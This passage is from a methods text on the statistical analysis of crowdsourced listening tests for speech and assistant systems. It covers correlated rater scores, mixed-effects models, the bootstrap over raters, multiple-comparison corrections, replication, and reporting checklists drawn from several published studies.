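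Published studies often ignore the correlation between ratings from the same worker. In each of Kim's comparisons of smart-glasses assistants, 100 workers judged three pairs of videos each. Two versions of the new assistant beat the older one, with p-values of 0.01 and 0.02, which match a simple test that ignores ties and treats every judgement as independent. If each worker's three answers were correlated at 0.2, the variance would be 1.4 times as large and the p-values would be about 0.03 and 0.05. The first result would still be significant at the 0.05 level, and the second would be borderline.

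### A model with rater and clip effects

A mixed-effects model allows for differences between raters and between clips. It adds the systems to the crossed random-effects model that Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues used, and treats every rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + system + rater + rater's taste for the system + clip + noise

The experimenter arranges the data with one row per rating and columns for the system, the rater and the clip. The system effects are "fixed", meaning they are the quantities the experimenter wants to estimate. The rater and clip effects are "random" because the raters and clips are samples, and the model estimates how much raters and clips in general vary. The software then reports the difference between two systems, with a standard error that accounts for variation among raters and clips.

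The rater term describes harshness, which drops out of the comparison if every rater hears both systems. The taste term does not drop out, because it describes people who like one voice more than others do. When every rater hears both systems, the variance of the difference is:

2 × (V_taste / raters + V_clip / clips + V_noise / ratings)

The three V terms are the variances of the taste, clip and noise effects. The last number is the total ratings per system, and clips are also counted per system. If the variances are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, four designs with the same 400 ratings per system give very different precision.

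| Raters | Clips per system | Ratings per rater for each system | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 20 | 8 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 50 | 8 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 4 | 0.08 |

The first design is the weakest because 20 people and 20 clips are small samples, however many ratings they produce. In the Blizzard data, the same systems got substantially different average scores from groups of listeners who had heard different sentences. If both systems read the same sentences, the statistical model can also include a sentence effect, which removes the differences between easy and hard sentences from the comparison.

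Some researchers standardise each rater's scores instead, by subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. This greatly changed the ranking in Haq and colleagues' study, where a system called Lan-Bridge fell from second of ten to ninth. Standardising works well if every rater hears a similar mix of systems. If one rater gets mostly good clips and another mostly bad ones, standardising sets both raters' averages to zero and removes a real difference in quality. When the two rankings disagree this much, the experimenter should check how evenly the systems were spread over the raters.

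### Resampling raters

The bootstrap is simpler and makes fewer assumptions. It draws new groups of raters from the existing group to estimate how much the result would change with different raters.

1. Take the list of retained raters. Say there are 60.
2. Draw 60 names from it at random, putting each name back after drawing it. Some raters will appear twice or more, and some not at all.
3. Collect all the ratings of each rater drawn. Anyone drawn twice counts twice.
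4. Calculate each system's average from these ratings, and the difference between the systems.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times.
6. Sort the differences and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest is the 95% confidence interval.

When bootstrapping a confidence interval, it is important to resample whole raters. Suppose six raters score 20 clips of each of two voices, and voice A leads by 0.3 points on average. The individual raters' gaps in favour of A are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0, −0.2 and −0.2. Treating all 240 ratings as independent, with a standard deviation of 0.8, gives an interval from 0.1 to 0.5, which makes A look clearly better. Resampling whole raters gives an interval from about −0.1 to 0.8, because the lead comes from two raters who strongly prefer A. Even that interval is too narrow, because six raters are too few to estimate well how much raters in general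 differ.

This procedure keeps the clips fixed. If the claim is about a system in general, the experimenter should also draw the clips at random in the same way. Naderi and colleagues drew individual votes for their confidence intervals, so their figures fit tests in which nearly every vote for a condition comes from a different person.

Comparing many systems also produces false alarms. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equal, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about two significant differences. Wester and colleagues used a 1% level and then applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests.

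### Repeating the study

Every method so far uses one set of data to estimate how much the results would vary between runs. Repeating the whole study measures that variation directly, including variation from sources no formula covers, such as which people happen to be online that week.

Haq and colleagues repeated their own rating collection on Mechanical Turk. In the first run, the audio ratings separated 23 of the 45 pairs of systems at the 5% level, and ratings from people who only read the translations separated 21. The correlation between the two runs was positive but weak for the audio ratings, and slightly weaker for the text-only ratings.

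Haq and colleagues take this as a sign that audio gives more reliable ratings than text, but the more important finding is that reliability was weak for both. The standardised averages of the nine machine systems ranged only from 0.04 to 0.19, with about 470 ratings each. Chance alone would typically move each average by about 0.05 if all the ratings were independent, and probably by more here because they came from only 48 people. Many of the systems could easily have swapped places. A reader who saw only the first run, with its 23 significant pairs, would have trusted the ranking far too much.

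The result may be specific to hard comparisons. Naderi and Cutler's five runs and Lechler and colleagues' repeated MUSHRA tests gave much more consistent results, though mostly for systems that differed clearly.

Repeating the whole collection doubles the cost, so few studies will do it. An experimenter can instead split the planned ratings into two halves, collect them from different raters a week apart, and publish the scores from each half. This costs almost nothing extra. If the halves rank two systems in opposite orders, the study hasn't shown which is better.

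### What to report

The details of a listening test can change its outcome. *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS* (2023), by Chiang and colleagues, describes more than ten rating tests of the same clips from the same three text-to-speech models. The tests differed only in details of the procedure, but they produced at least three different rankings of the models. If two of the models were close in quality, some of the changes may have been chance. The researchers could not tell which ranking was right, so their only guideline is to report every detail. They found that most papers on speech synthesis leave some out.

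A reader needs at least the following to judge the data.

- The platform, the dates, and every entry filter with its threshold.
- The exact question, scale labels and instructions. With the scoresheet, the average for one of Varadhan and colleagues' Tamil voices rose from 65 to 82.
- How the audio was prepared. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) warns that differences in volume between systems affect naturalness ratings, and that raters may simply prefer one system's speaker. In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (2021), the researchers brought clips from 187 sources to the same loudness and sampling rate before anyone rated them.
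- Each check, the rule for failing it, and whether the researchers chose the rule before seeing the data.
- The number of people recruited and retained, and the number of ratings before and after filtering. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues dropped 20 of their 42 raters but lost only 5% of the ratings, because those 20 had each rated fewer than ten items.
- The ratings per clip and the clips per system. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* reports about 392,000 "rater sessions", each of which is one person judging one clip, so the figure does not give the number of people.
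- The agreement coefficient, with its form: which distance for alpha, which ICC, and whether it describes one rater or the average.
- The confidence intervals, and whether they allow for several ratings by the same person.
- The pay per task, the typical time taken, and what happened to people who failed.

Recent evaluations give only some of this information. The table checks Kim's study, *Style Amnesia* by Lin and colleagues, and the study of spoken translations against part of the list.

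| Item | Kim | *Style Amnesia* | Haq and colleagues, audio test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Mechanical Turk | Mechanical Turk | Mechanical Turk |
| Entry filters | Not stated | Four, with thresholds | Native English speakers |
| Check and rule | One comparison with silence; failing excludes the worker | One spoken check; failing means rejection | About 20 test items in 100; statistical test and manual review |
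| People recruited | 100 per comparison | Not stated | 242 |
| Kept after checks | 252 to 267 of 300 judgements | Number rejected not stated | 48 people, about 5,300 ratings |
| Ratings per clip | Not stated | 3 | Not stated; about 1, judging by the totals |
| Agreement between raters | Not stated | Not stated | Not calculated |
| Pay | About $200 in total | $0.15 per task | The platform's minimum rate; nothing for rejected work |

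None of the three reports a coefficient for agreement between raters. *Style Amnesia* reports Cohen's kappa of 0.809 for accent and 0.476 for emotion, but these figures measure agreement between an automatic judge and people. The lower figure could mean that the judge is poor at recognising emotion, or that the three raters often disagreed about it. The second explanation is plausible because Lin and colleagues mention agreement of 0.27 to 0.43 in well-known collections of emotional speech, but we would need the agreement between their own raters to know whether it is correct.

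The missing pay details matter too. Haq and colleagues approved the work of 52 of their 242 raters and did not pay for the rejected tasks, each with 100 items and up to 20 minutes of audio. Some of the other 190 raters probably never listened, but when four in five fail, readers should be able to check whether the test was too hard for those who did. The researchers would have to publish the discarded scores to make that possible.
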